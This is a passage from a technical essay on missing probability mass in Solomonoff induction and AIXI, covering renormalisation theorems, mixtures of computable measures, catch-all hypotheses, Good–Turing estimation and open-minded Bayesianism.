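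The comparison with Bayesian agents is less impressive. Each agent in this experiment was certain of one corner of the allowed range, and only one of the four corners, where the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, favours arm 1. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the range would also choose arm 2.

In another experiment, the agent does learn. One arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world may be safe or risky, and in a risky world the 0.7 arm occasionally gives a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has probabilities for which arm is the 0.7 arm, but not for whether the world is safe or risky. It therefore learns which arm is the 0.7 arm and then avoids it.

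The table shows the median regret, over many runs, of agents that always choose the arm with the highest value. Regret is the expected reward an agent gives up over a whole run compared with the best policy for the true world.

| Chance that the world is risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
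| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In the mostly risky setting, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian who knew the true odds, and far better than one who was badly wrong about them. Thompson sampling, a more exploratory strategy, hardly helped the mistaken Bayesian, which still had a catastrophe in 64.5% of runs. In the mostly safe setting, however, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian's.

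These figures fit runs of 100 pulls in which the trap has a 1% chance of catastrophe each time. Each pull of the trap lowers expected reward by 9.6, so in a risky world the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled it once before learning to avoid it. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm lowers expected reward by 0.4, so a regret of 39.6 means that the agent chose the worse arm 99 times out of 100. It had little chance to discover that the world was safe, because the worse arm behaves identically in both kinds of world. AIXI on its cliff has the same problem, since it can't learn that a jump is harmless without jumping.

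On the same figures, a Bayesian who already knows which arm gives the higher reward should avoid it if the probability of a risky world is above 4%, because at 4% its expected value is 0.7 − 0.04 × 10 = 0.3, the same as the other arm's. The Bayesian with a prior of 1% was below this threshold and did badly as a result, but one with a prior of 5% or 10% would have been cautious too. The experiment shows that maximin protects an agent against a badly wrong prior, but a moderately cautious prior would have given much of the same protection.

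Although Aryal and colleagues limit their agent to a finite number of outcomes and a few hypotheses, its regret still grows in proportion to the number of steps. The problems also don't include sequences of dependent decisions, where the stored value of other branches would matter most.

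## Removing the gap

Both readings interpret the missing mass but leave the gap in place. An agent could instead fill the gap first, then use a single ordinary distribution to predict and act.

### Renormalisation

Solomonoff's own remedy rescales the probabilities at every step so that they sum to one. For any semimeasure ν, Leike and Hutter define the rescaled version by ν_norm(ε) = 1 and

ν_norm(xa) = ν_norm(x) × ν(xa) / Σ_b ν(xb),

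where the sum runs over all the symbols that might follow x. For the coloured light, red gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and blue gets 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. Waiting is then worth 6.25, so the agent should wait rather than take a sure 6.

Renormalising gives 0.125 of the missing 0.2 to red and 0.075 to blue, the same ratio as the rest of the mass. If the 0.2 belongs to a program that has stopped printing, renormalising assumes that the fact that it stopped carries no information about the next colour. A weather service could treat an absent forecaster this way if absences are random, but not if the forecaster tends to miss the days before storms.

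The rescaled distribution is one of many possible completions, and a different one can change the agent's choice. If the agent split the 0.2 evenly, waiting would be worth 6, so it would take a sure 6.1 instead. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) concede in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that Solomonoff's normalisation is not unique, but consider it the most attractive philosophically and technically.

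Wyeth's *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* mentions an alternative to Solomonoff's method, which is to rescale each hypothesis separately before mixing. Suppose one hypothesis gives red 0.4 and blue 0.1, another gives red 0.2 and blue 0.8, and the agent weights them equally. The mixture gives red 0.3 and blue 0.45, so Solomonoff's method gives red a probability of 0.3/0.75 = 0.4. Rescaling the hypotheses separately raises the first one's probability for red to 0.8 and leaves the second unchanged, so the average is 0.5. The results differ because Solomonoff's method gives the first hypothesis, which has lost half its mass, half as much weight as the second when predicting the next symbol, while the alternative weights them equally.

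One could also discard every program that will ever stop and rescale the remaining weights. Suppose the agent gives weight 0.25 to a program that prints red for ever, 0.25 to one that prints a single red and stops, 0.3 to one that prints blue for ever and 0.2 to one that prints nothing. Solomonoff's method still gives red 0.625. Discarding both programs that stop leaves 0.25 for red and 0.3 for blue, so red gets only about 0.45 after rescaling. This is less than the 0.5 the semimeasure already gave red, so the result isn't a completion. Red loses probability because the method discards the program that prints a single red, even though that program stops only after printing it.

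Renormalising can be an optimistic choice for an agent that acts. In the perilous environment, action 2 loses half the remaining mass each time, and the only reward with positive probability after it is 2. After renormalising, action 2 gives reward 2 with certainty, so always taking it has value 2. No completion gives a higher value if 2 is the highest possible reward. If an action loses all the mass at once, the formula divides zero by zero and is undefined. This can happen in a single hypothesis, but not in the universal mixture, which gives every finite sequence a positive probability.

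### A pattern among arbitrary bits

The strongest evidence for renormalising comes from a prediction problem that Hutter posed in the 2000s. In a sequence such as 00110000…, each even-numbered bit copies the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. A child would soon learn to predict the even bits. Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't guarantee that the universal mixture will, because the theorem assumes that a computable measure generates the whole sequence, and the odd bits might come from a source that no program can describe.

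Many learning tasks have this form. A classifier receives images and their labels in turn, but must predict only the labels. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives the example of telling black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule is simple, but any realistic distribution over films would be extremely complex.

Lattimore and colleagues proved that the renormalised mixture can learn such rules. Their Theorem 10 concerns a computable function that reads the history and either predicts the next bit or declines to. If the function predicts infinitely often and is always right when it does, the renormalised mixture's probability for the correct bit tends to one at the positions where the function predicts. The other bits can be anything.

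The proof turns each wrong prediction into an end marker. Suppose the history is x, the rule predicts 1, and we want to know the weight on programs that print x followed by 0. Because the rule is computable, we can watch a program's output and stop it right after the first bit that differs from the rule's prediction. Every program that prints x0 then becomes a program that prints exactly x0 and halts.

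Programs that print a given string x and then halt are rare compared with programs whose output begins with x. Let m(x) be the total weight of the first kind and ξ(x) the total weight of the second. If x is a run of n zeros, ξ(x) stays above a fixed positive number as n grows, because one program prints zeros forever. But m(x) tends to zero, because a program that stops after n zeros has to contain n in some form. Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky had shown in unpublished work that m(x)/ξ(x) tends to zero along every infinite sequence.

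Changing the last bit of a string adds only a fixed number of bits to a program, so m(x0) is at most a constant times m(x1). Putting these facts together gives

ξ_norm(0 | x) ≤ ξ(x0)/ξ(x1) ≤ C × m(x1)/ξ(x1) → 0

for some constant C. The wrong bit's probability therefore tends to zero.

The function has to return something for every history, even if only "no prediction". Theorem 11 relaxes this slightly, requiring an answer only for histories that occur in the actual sequence. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that the result fails for functions that run forever instead of returning "no prediction", since we could never be sure that such a function wasn't about to make a prediction.

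Bauwens and Kuznetsov found no public proof of the unpublished lemma, so they proved convergence in a different way. They imagined a game in which one player gradually reveals the mixture's probabilities and the other builds a semimeasure that keeps the errors small. Their method also shows that the squares of m(x)/ξ(x) have a finite sum along any sequence, which implies the lemma.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov also answered an open question from Lattimore and colleagues about how fast the mixture learns. If a k-bit program generates the whole sequence, the probabilities that the mixture gives to wrong bits add up to at most about 0.69k. Lattimore and colleagues hoped for a similar limit on selected bits, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov showed that the sum can be infinite even for the copying rule. The sum grows very slowly, and the sum of the squared errors is always finite. Still, a predictor can become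 nearly certain that the pattern will hold at each next step while expecting it to break eventually.

### How the unnormalised mixture fails

Lattimore and colleagues prove in Theorem 12 that, without renormalisation, the universal mixture can fail to learn the copying rule. For at least one sequence that obeys the rule, the mixture's probability for the correct even bit keeps falling below one by at least a fixed amount.

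They first construct a string z after which almost all the mass is missing. They choose a number n and start with the empty string. They approximate the mixture from below until one of the two possible next bits is found to give a string with probability above 2⁻ⁿ, then add the other bit and repeat. Each step leaves behind more than 2⁻ⁿ of probability, so there are at most 2ⁿ steps. When the steps end, each one-bit continuation of z has probability at most 2⁻ⁿ.

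The string z is much more probable than that. A program that contains n can carry out the whole procedure and print z one bit at a time. Writing down n takes roughly 2 log₂ n bits, so this program gives z a probability of around 1/n², up to a constant factor. After printing the last bit of z, the program keeps running, waiting for another continuation to cross the threshold, which never happens. With n = 20, and ignoring constant factors, z has a probability of about 0.0025 and its two continuations together have at most 0.000002, so less than a thousandth of the mass remains.

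Joining such strings end to end produces an infinite sequence on which almost all the mass is missing again and again. The earlier strings can change the probabilities after a new string by only a limited factor, so a large enough n for each new string outweighs their effect.

The last step is to write every bit twice, which makes the sequence obey the copying rule. A translator can run another program and print each of its bits twice, holding back the second copy until the other program prints its next bit. If that program prints no more bits, the translator stops between the two copies of the last bit, just before an even bit. The universal mixture contains this translator, so the missing mass just before even bits in the doubled sequence is at least a fixed fraction of the missing mass in the original.

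The mixture fails only because part of its mass is on neither bit. Theorem 10 implies that the wrong bit's probability becomes negligible compared with the right one's, and Lattimore and colleagues note that the right bit's probability never falls below some positive number. Someone who guesses the more likely bit will therefore be correct every time from some point on.

The failure may also depend on how one defines the mixture. Bauwens and Kuznetsov use a broader definition than Lattimore and colleagues, and they think the result holds for some universal mixtures but not all.

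### Does the theorem favour ignorance?

Wyeth explains the difference by arguing that if the missing mass is "simply unallocated", it is fairly natural to give it to the programs that do make predictions. Imprecise probability is designed for cases where no hypothesis is true, and the arbitrary odd bits create such a case. Renormalising should therefore help here, and it does. He says he has never heard another sensible high-level explanation.

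The explanation fits the failing sequence well. Its mass disappears because some programs wait for something that never happens, which has nothing to do with whether the sequence is about to end. An agent that treated the gap as a risk would repeatedly assign substantial probability to an ending that never comes. The earlier theorem that AIXI's estimated risk tends to zero doesn't apply here, because it assumes a computable environment.

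But Lattimore and colleagues assume from the start that the sequence is infinite, so any probability of an ending is wasted. Someone who holds the termination reading can use that information too. Given that the history is x and that another symbol is coming, the probability that this symbol is a is

ν(xa) / Σ_b ν(xb),

which is exactly Solomonoff's formula. Renormalising is therefore also what an agent should do if it believes in endings but learns at each step that this isn't one. The theorem shows that a predictor should renormalise when it knows there will be a next symbol, and both readings can accept that.

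Treating the mass as unallocated doesn't guarantee success either. Suppose the agent splits the missing share evenly between 0 and 1 at every step. On the failing sequence, that share keeps returning to at least some fixed size, so the wrong bit keeps getting at least half that amount and the agent never learns the rule. An agent that keeps the whole set of completions doesn't learn it either, because its lower probability for the correct bit is no higher than the unnormalised probability. Solomonoff's method succeeds because it divides the missing mass in proportion to the remaining predictions, which increasingly favour the correct bit. Wyeth claims only that his view "somewhat" justifies this normalisation, which seems right.

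Bauwens and Kuznetsov describe another fix that leaves the gap in place. Their "online" mixture takes the inputs as given and assigns probabilities only to the labels, much as AIXI's environments take the agent's actions as given. If a k-bit program computes the right labels, this mixture gives the whole infinite sequence of correct labels a probability of at least about 2⁻ᵏ. Missing mass and mass on wrong labels both reduce that probability, so neither can remain large for ever. Even without renormalising, the amounts by which the correct label's probability falls short of 1 at each step add up to at most about 0.69k plus a constant. The renormalised ordinary mixture does worse on some sequences, where its errors can add up to infinity.

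So the failure depends both on the gap and on the ordinary mixture having to predict the arbitrary bits. Each of these bits takes weight away from the copying rule while still allowing for programs that fit the history by accident and then stop producing output. Wyeth draws a similar lesson in *Cognitive Tech from Algorithmic Information Theory*: "updating on the unpredictable can damage your beliefs about the predictable." The online mixture works only if someone knows in advance which bits are inputs, whereas the renormalised mixture finds the pattern without that information.

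### Admitting only complete hypotheses

An agent has no missing probability mass if its hypotheses are all full probability measures and their weights sum to one. Some current work takes this approach. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), for example, uses the class of all computable measures. But no program can list all of these measures and nothing else.

Solomonoff's theorem guarantees convergence with probability one, which still allows failures on a set of sequences with probability zero. In *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences*, Hutter and Muchnik (2004) built a universal mixture that fails on a sequence of fair coin flips that passes every computable test of randomness. It keeps giving the next bit a probability of at least 2/3 instead of 1/2. They also showed that D, a mixture of all the computable measures, does converge on every sequence that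 passes the tests.

They also found a compromise mixture that a program can approach from below. It counts a semimeasure's predictions for sequences of length n only if the semimeasure has lost less than 1/n of its total mass by then, which a program can confirm from lower bounds alone. Full measures always pass this test, and any semimeasure that loses a fixed share of its mass eventually fails it. The mixture still has a gap, because it dominates every computable measure and a program can approach it from below. But on random sequences, its predictions converge to those of D.

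Hutter and Muchnik conjectured that no program could approximate D itself, even through guesses that rise and fall before settling. Leike and Hutter's result about discarding programs with finite output seems to support this. Their proof uses a program that prints a label for a number n and then starts an endless series of searches, printing a bit after each success. It prints forever only if every search succeeds. For some families of searches, no method of revising guesses can eventually settle correctly, for every n, whether the program prints forever.

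In August 2026, Wyeth, Aram Ebtekar and Hutter found a way around the sorting problem, which is to repair the defective programs instead of excluding them. A program that computes a measure must be able to return, for any sequence and any desired accuracy, a narrow interval that contains the sequence's probability. The construction puts all these requests in a fixed order and processes them in stages:

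1. At stage t, it gives the program up to t steps for each request, and it stops at the first request that the program doesn't complete in time.
2. It checks that the intervals are as narrow as they should be, that the empty sequence has probability one, and that the probabilities of continuations can add up correctly. If a check fails, the construction never goes past that point, even at later stages.
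3. It chooses a full measure that fits all the intervals accepted so far. One suitable rule goes through the sequences in alphabetical order and gives each as much probability as the intervals allow.

Suppose a program puts the probability of a first red light between 0.49 and 0.51 and then runs forever on the next request. If red comes before blue in the alphabet, the repaired measure gives "red forever" a probability of 0.51 and "blue, then red forever" a probability of 0.49.

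If the program computes a measure, the accepted intervals narrow to that measure and the repair changes nothing. Otherwise, the construction accepts only finitely many intervals, and the measure chosen to fit them is computable because another program could contain the finite list. Every program therefore gets a computable measure, and every computable measure appears at least once. The requests follow a fixed order because a program could otherwise skip one and complete infinitely many others, and the measure chosen to fit all those intervals might not be computable.

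The final step mixes the repaired measures with positive weights that sum to one, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A program can approximate this mixture by running the construction to later and later stages. But a slow program looks like a silent one at first, and its temporary measure may give red too much probability. The estimate for red then falls when the program's own interval arrives. So the construction does not approximate the mixture from below, which is impossible for any universal full measure.

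Prediction does not become harder, because the universal mixture's conditional probabilities have the same limitation. The convergence guarantee still holds, because every computable measure has a positive weight in the new mixture.

The construction shows that some mixture of all the computable measures can be approximated, which is enough to give a universal predictor without a gap. It doesn't settle Hutter and Muchnik's conjecture for their choice of weights, which gives defective programs no weight.

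### Which mixture predicts better?

Log loss is one way to compare these mixtures. A predictor's total log loss on a sequence is −log₂ of the probability it gave that sequence, so halving the probability adds one bit. One predictor dominates another if its log loss on every sequence exceeds the other's by at most a fixed number of bits. All the mixtures discussed here dominate every computable measure.

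Hutter and Muchnik proved that D does not dominate the universal mixture ξ. We can see why from the strings that make the unnormalised mixture fail. With Hutter and Muchnik's weights, ξ dominates D, so D can't give a sequence much more probability than ξ does. If z is one of these strings, both continuations of z have a tiny probability under ξ and therefore under D. D has no gap, so its probability for z is the sum of those two probabilities. The universal mixture gives z far more probability because it includes the program that prints z and then waits for ever. The difference in log loss is about n − 2 log₂ n bits, which grows without limit as n increases.

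The new mixture doesn't dominate ξ either, and on some infinite sequences its predictions are worse than ξ's by an ever-growing number of bits. It is less clear whether ξ dominates the new mixture. A program may complete a huge number of requests before it stops producing output, and describing where it stopped can take many more bits than the program itself. The repaired measure may then have a much smaller weight in ξ than in the new mixture.

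| Predictor | Has a gap | How a program can approximate it | Log loss compared with ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal mixture ξ | Yes | From below | Same |
| Renormalised ξ | No | By guesses that settle | Never higher, sometimes lower by any amount |
| ξ without programs that stop, rescaled | No | Not possible for some universal computers | Sometimes higher by any amount |
| New mixture of computable measures | No | By guesses that settle | Sometimes higher by any amount |

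The renormalised mixture does well in this comparison because rescaling can only raise the probability of a sequence. The mixture keeps the contribution of programs that predict correctly for a while and then stop producing output, and it has no missing probability. This is a reason to include semimeasures among the hypotheses even if the final predictor is a full measure.

### Are semimeasures still worth having?

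Sterkenburg asks why anyone who has given up on a computable predictor should still accept semimeasures, when a mixture of computable measures would do. Until 2026, a defender could reply that a computer could at least approximate a predictor built from semimeasures. The new construction greatly weakens that reply, since a program can approximate both kinds of predictor in the limit.

Sterkenburg also doubts that being within reach in this sense is worth much. Someone who must predict by a deadline has to decide when to stop refining the estimate. If a program makes that decision, the resulting predictor is computable, so Putnam's diagonal argument applies and the predictor isn't universal. If no program can make it, we still don't have a usable method. This objection applies equally to the universal mixture, its renormalised version and the new mixture.

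He takes this objection to renormalising further. If we are willing to use a predictor that a program can approximate only in the limit, he asks, why not mix all the measures that a program can approximate in the limit? That mixture would be more general, but a version of Putnam's argument shows that it would not belong to the class of measures it mixes. The same happens at every higher level of computability.

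Semimeasures still have some advantages. All universal mixtures agree up to a constant factor, but mixtures of computable measures can differ by more than that depending on their weights, so no choice among them is as standard. Semimeasures are also useful for some proofs about agents, and for sources that might really stop, like Campbell's black box.

The gap is avoidable when the only task is to predict a sequence that always continues, and renormalising is at least as good as leaving the gap in place. For an agent that acts, it also matters what replaces the missing mass. If someone built AIXI's environments with the new construction, then whenever a program stopped producing output, the alphabetical rule would fill the rest of its future with whichever percept came first in the alphabet. The agent would have a reason to seek out histories after which its programs stop producing output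 if that percept carried the highest reward, and to avoid them if it carried the lowest.

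## Reserving probability for hypotheses nobody has thought of

The universal mixture has a hypothesis for every program, so it omits no computable process. Scientists consider far fewer hypotheses. A physicist comparing two theories may suspect that the truth is a third theory that nobody has stated. She could then divide 0.9 of her belief between the two and reserve the other 0.1.

Statisticians argued over whether it makes sense to reserve probability for unknown hypotheses in a 1962 discussion, reprinted in the Error Statistics blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2015). George Barnard objected that the probabilities of hypotheses sum to one only if we can list every hypothesis that might explain the data, and he thought we never can. Leonard Savage answered that we can complete any list by adding "something else". Barnard then asked for the probability that a penny lands heads given "something else".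 Savage had already conceded that such probabilities would be vague.

The philosopher Abner Shimony called "something else" the catch-all hypothesis. Savage thought its probability was usually very small. According to Wesley Salmon's *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* (1990), Shimony wanted it to be fairly high, because science is difficult and scientists have often had to choose among theories before anyone had thought of the right one. Shimony also advised against giving the catch-all a numerical probability, according to *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2015). But he did not want it to crowd out other hypotheses, and his central principle in *Vindication* is that any seriously proposed hypothesis should start with enough probability to have a chance of winning.

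### The missing likelihood

Suppose the physicist gives her first theory a prior probability of 0.6, her second theory 0.3 and the catch-all 0.1. She then runs an experiment. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the data, and here it is 0.02 for the first theory, 0.01 for the second and an unknown q for the catch-all. By Bayes' theorem, the first theory's new probability is

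0.6 × 0.02 / (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × q) = 0.012 / (0.015 + 0.1q).

| q | First theory | Second theory | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.0167 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.87 |

A Bayesian must choose a value for q or a prior over its possible values, which is equivalent. Someone using imprecise probabilities can instead report that the first theory's probability is between 0.10 and 0.80.

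Ignoring the reserve and dividing by the total probability of the data under the two stated theories amounts to setting q to 0, as in the first row of the table. An agent that conditions its mixture in the usual way does this to unused weight. In effect, it assumes that whatever it observes refutes every theory it hasn't thought of. In the second row, q equals the average likelihood of the two stated theories, so the reserve stays at 0.10. Keeping the reserve constant also requires an assumption, that the unknown theories predict the data exactly as well as the known ones do.

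Salmon calls the likelihood of the catch-all "totally intractable". The catch-all is true if any theory outside the list is true. Some of those theories would make the data certain and others would make it impossible, so q depends on how much weight each theory deserves. To estimate q, we would have to guess the future history of science.

Salmon's example comes from nineteenth-century optics. When sunlight passes through certain gases, dark lines appear in its spectrum, because the gas blocks light of one precise wavelength but lets through light of almost the same wavelength. David Brewster, who discovered the effect, thought the wave theory of light could not explain it, but he couldn't explain it with the particle theory either. Salmon says that, in hindsight, the catch-all looked very strong at that point. The lines later contributed to the overthrow of classical physics, but nobody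 in Brewster's time could have calculated how probable they were under a theory that didn't exist yet.

More data doesn't solve the problem. If a second, independent experiment gives the same likelihoods for the two stated theories, the first theory's probability could be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.89, because the catch-all may contain a theory that predicted both results with certainty. The range has widened, as it can whenever an agent conditions every distribution in a credal set. An upper limit on q would help. If the physicist accepts that q is at most 0.05 in the first experiment, the first theory's probability is at least 0.6.

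*A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) splits the catch-all into smaller hypotheses. It considers supersymmetry and grand unification, two ideas that go beyond the accepted theory of particle physics. For each piece of evidence that these ideas could explain, the model adds a hypothesis that some other new theory explains it. Physicists then have to judge how likely such a theory is to exist, instead of how well an unknown theory would predict the evidence.

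In the earlier example, this replaces one difficult question with another. If a share s of the reserve belongs to theories that make the data certain, and the rest to theories that make it impossible, then q equals s. Estimating s may still be easier than estimating q directly, since physicists have some experience of how often rival explanations turn up.

### Comparing only the stated theories

Salmon's solution is to compare theories only with each other. In every row of the table, the first theory is four times as probable as the second, because its prior and its likelihood are both twice as high. This ratio doesn't depend on q, so the physicist can decide which theory to prefer without knowing q.

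She does need q for other decisions. A ticket that pays 10 if the first theory is true is worth 8 if q is 0 and about 1 if q is 1, so she can't decide from the ratio of 4 alone whether to buy it for 5. Barnard made the same objection in 1962, that comparing two hypotheses doesn't give the odds on either of them "as against the rest of the universe".

Dennis Lindley replied that all probabilities are conditional, and that this one is conditional on nothing new turning up. But Barnard pointed out that we then can't compare probabilities that rest on different lists. If one penny has a one-third chance of being unbiased given one list of alternatives, and another penny has the same chance given a different list, we have no reason to treat the pennies alike. E. S. Pearson suggested that people start out knowing their probabilities are conditional, but "when you come to the answer you forget about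 it".

### Counting what has appeared once

In some cases, we can measure how much probability to reserve. Suppose a biologist catches 1,000 moths at random and finds 50 species that each appear exactly once. To estimate the chance that the next moth belongs to a species she hasn't seen, she can divide the number of species that appeared once by the size of the sample:

50 / 1,000 = 0.05.

This is the Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to work by Alan Turing and I. J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) describes a use in genetics, where researchers estimate the chance of finding new genetic variants to decide how many more genomes to sequence. Statisticians also use "missing mass" for the total probability of the kinds that a sample lacks. The probabilities the biologist assigns to the species she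 has seen should sum to about 0.95.

Leaving out one observation at a time, as *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) does, shows why the method works. For 50 of the 1,000 moths, no other moth in the sample belongs to the same species. So 5% of the moths would have belonged to a new species if they had been drawn last. If the draws are independent and come from the same distribution, the next moth is in the same position as each moth we left out, so we can estimate its chance of belonging to a new species at about 5%.

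The reasoning applies to a sample of 999 rather than 1,000, so the estimate is too high on average, but by less than 0.0004. Chance is a larger source of error. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the worst-case average squared error for a sample of size n is between 0.608/n and 0.617/n. With 1,000 moths, the typical error is therefore about 0.025 at worst.

A small absolute error can still be large relative to the risk. If the true chance is 0.0001 and the estimate is 0.001, the estimate is ten times too high, which matters if an unseen kind could be catastrophic. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) notes that the proportional error of the Good–Turing estimate may not shrink to zero even as the sample grows. It does shrink to zero if the probabilities of rare kinds fall off regularly enough. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme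 for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator can avoid the problem without some restriction on the distribution.

The method also depends on random sampling. If the biologist moves to another forest, her count from the first may be misleading. The physicist can't use the method at all to decide whether 0.1 is the right size for her reserve, because scientific theories are not random draws from a fixed population.

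A different assumption can change the answer greatly. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) describes an older rule, due to Augustus De Morgan, that gives a new species the probability 1/(N + t + 1) after N observations of t known species. If the 1,000 moths belong to 200 species, this is 1/1,201, or about 0.0008. The Good–Turing estimate is 60 times as high because it uses the number of species seen only once.

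We can estimate the missing probability well without knowing which outcomes it covers. Suppose the biologist estimates a probability of about 0.05 that the next moth belongs to a new species. A ticket that pays 10 if it does is then worth about 0.5, as with any known risk. Suppose also that the known blue species have a total probability of 0.3. The probability that the next moth is blue is then between 0.3 and 0.35, because the biologist doesn't know whether a new species would be blue.

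### Contamination

The statistician Peter Huber described this kind of ignorance in 1964 with a model of data that may contain gross errors:

(1 − ε)P + εQ.

P is a known distribution, ε is a known share between 0 and 1, and Q can be any distribution. For the coloured light, let P give red a probability of 0.625 and blue 0.375, and let ε be 0.2. The known part gives red 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, and Q can add anything from 0 to 0.2. Red's probability therefore lies between 0.5 and 0.7, the same range the agent has on the ignorance reading.

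Huber's set is the core of a semimeasure that loses all its missing mass at the start. Wyeth and Hutter's example of a fair coin that has lost half its mass is a contamination model with an ε of 1/2. Other semimeasures also lose mass at later steps, so the contamination model doesn't describe them.

Huber wanted methods that work tolerably well whatever Q is. Suppose that 10% of a large set of measurements are errors and the other 90% follow a normal distribution. A single huge error can move the average any distance. But the errors can move the median, the middle measurement, by at most about 0.14 standard deviations. The shift is largest when all the errors lie on the same side of the median. If they all lie above it, the half of the measurements below it are all good, and they make up 0.5/0.9, or about 56%, of the good measurements.

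So a statistician can learn a lot while knowing nothing about Q, but only because each measurement separately has a 10% chance of being an error. The physicist's Q instead covers every theory she hasn't thought of. Her two known theories have prior probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 within P, and ε is 0.1. A single unknown theory could account for all her data, so extra measurements don't outweigh it.

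In *Scope of Bayesian Reasoning*, Kyburg regards generalised conditioning of such a set as a natural extension of Bayes' theorem, although the statistician R. A. Fisher insisted on an exact prior.

### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn propose a way to add a hypothesis after the data have arrived. In their example, a food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She considers two hypotheses. If the kitchen follows the rules, each dish has a 1% chance of being infected, and if it doesn't, the chance is 20%. All five tests are positive. The probability of this is 10⁻¹⁰ if the kitchen follows the rules and 0.00032 if it doesn't, so with equal priors, she should now be almost certain that it doesn't.

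But then it occurs to her that the test strips might be contaminated, which would make every test positive. An ordinary Bayesian who started with only the first two hypotheses can't take this idea into account, because the probabilities of those two already sum to one. That leaves zero for contamination, and no evidence can raise a probability from zero.

Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore include a catch-all with a prior τ, which is above zero but has no definite value. They multiply the priors of the stated hypotheses by 1 − τ so that all the priors still sum to one. When the inspector thinks of the strips, she separates that hypothesis from the catch-all and decides what prior it should have had at the start. The ratio between the probabilities of the two old hypotheses doesn't change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives the example of doctors, who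 can do the same when someone discovers a new disease.

If the inspector gives all three hypotheses equal priors, contaminated strips are now 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. The old evidence supports the new hypothesis, and she doesn't order any more dishes. But her conclusion depends on the prior she chose in hindsight. If she thinks contaminated strips were initially only 1/3,125 as likely as a careless kitchen, the two explanations are now equally probable.

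In the "vocal" version of Wenmackers and Romeijn's theory, the inspector writes τ and the catch-all's unknown likelihood into every formula, which is cumbersome. In the "silent" version, she leaves out the catch-all and gives every probability conditional on one of her listed hypotheses being true. Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend using the silent version most of the time and switching to the vocal one when a new hypothesis appears.

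Leaving τ without a value also answers a worry raised by the philosopher John Earman. If a reserve starts at 0.1 and each new theory takes half of what remains, the tenth theory gets only about 0.0001, which may be too little for it to compete. An indefinite reserve can't run out in this way. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept the drawback that the inspector never learns how probable any hypothesis is outright. She can say only which hypotheses on her current list the evidence favours.

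They also leave open when she should start looking for a new hypothesis. A low likelihood under every existing hypothesis is not enough reason to start, because any particular sequence of 1,000 fair coin tosses has a tiny probability even under the correct hypothesis. They do not cover theories that require new kinds of observation either, since their framework fixes the possible observations in advance.

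### Hypotheses made to fit

Counting old data as evidence for new hypotheses also allows a hypothesis made to fit those data to become very probable. Suppose a fair coin has been tossed ten times. Someone now proposes that the coin was bound to give exactly those ten results and will land heads from now on. This hypothesis gives the data probability 1, while the fair coin hypothesis gives them 1/1,024. If the two have equal priors, the new hypothesis ends up with a probability of about 0.999. The next tails refutes it, but someone can propose another of the same kind after each refutation.

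*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's proposal lacks the usual Bayesian guarantee that an agent's beliefs will merge with the true hypothesis. The paper offers a "forward-looking" alternative that restores a version of the guarantee by giving a new hypothesis no credit for data that arrived before it was proposed.

This prevents an endless supply of hypotheses made to fit the evidence, but it also changes the advice to the food inspector. If contaminated strips get a probability of 0.01 when she thinks of them, the five positive tests she already has can't raise it. Each further positive test multiplies the odds of contaminated strips over a careless kitchen by five, so she needs three more before contaminated strips become the more likely explanation. It seems excessive to ignore the first five tests when the new explanation is so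 simple.

Universal induction can treat the two cases differently. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), a new hypothesis H should get the weight 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᴴ⁾ it would have had from the beginning, and old data can then count fully in its favor. A program that contains ten arbitrary coin results needs about ten extra bits to store them, which lowers its weight by a factor of about 1,024 and cancels its advantage in likelihood. "Every test is positive" takes far fewer bits to describe, so it keeps most of its advantage. The inspector would still have to choose a language for measuring complexity, and she can't always tell whether a shorter description exists.

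### The worth of the unforeseen

Economists have studied a similar problem in which people know that their actions may have consequences they can't describe. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, began with people who don't expect such surprises and asked how their beliefs should change when one occurs. Their answer was that the relative probabilities of the old possibilities should stay the same. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) writes this as

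π₁(E) / π₁(F) = π₀(E) / π₀(F),

where E and F are events the person could already describe, and π₀ and π₁ are their probabilities before and after the discovery. Wenmackers and Romeijn's inspector follows the same rule when she keeps the ratio between her two old hypotheses.

In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø consider people who expect surprises. Their example is a choice between an established medicine and a new one. Each can succeed or fail, but the new one might also have a side effect that nobody has imagined. They represent this third possibility as "none of the above" and prove that a person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if that outcome has a definite probability and utility.

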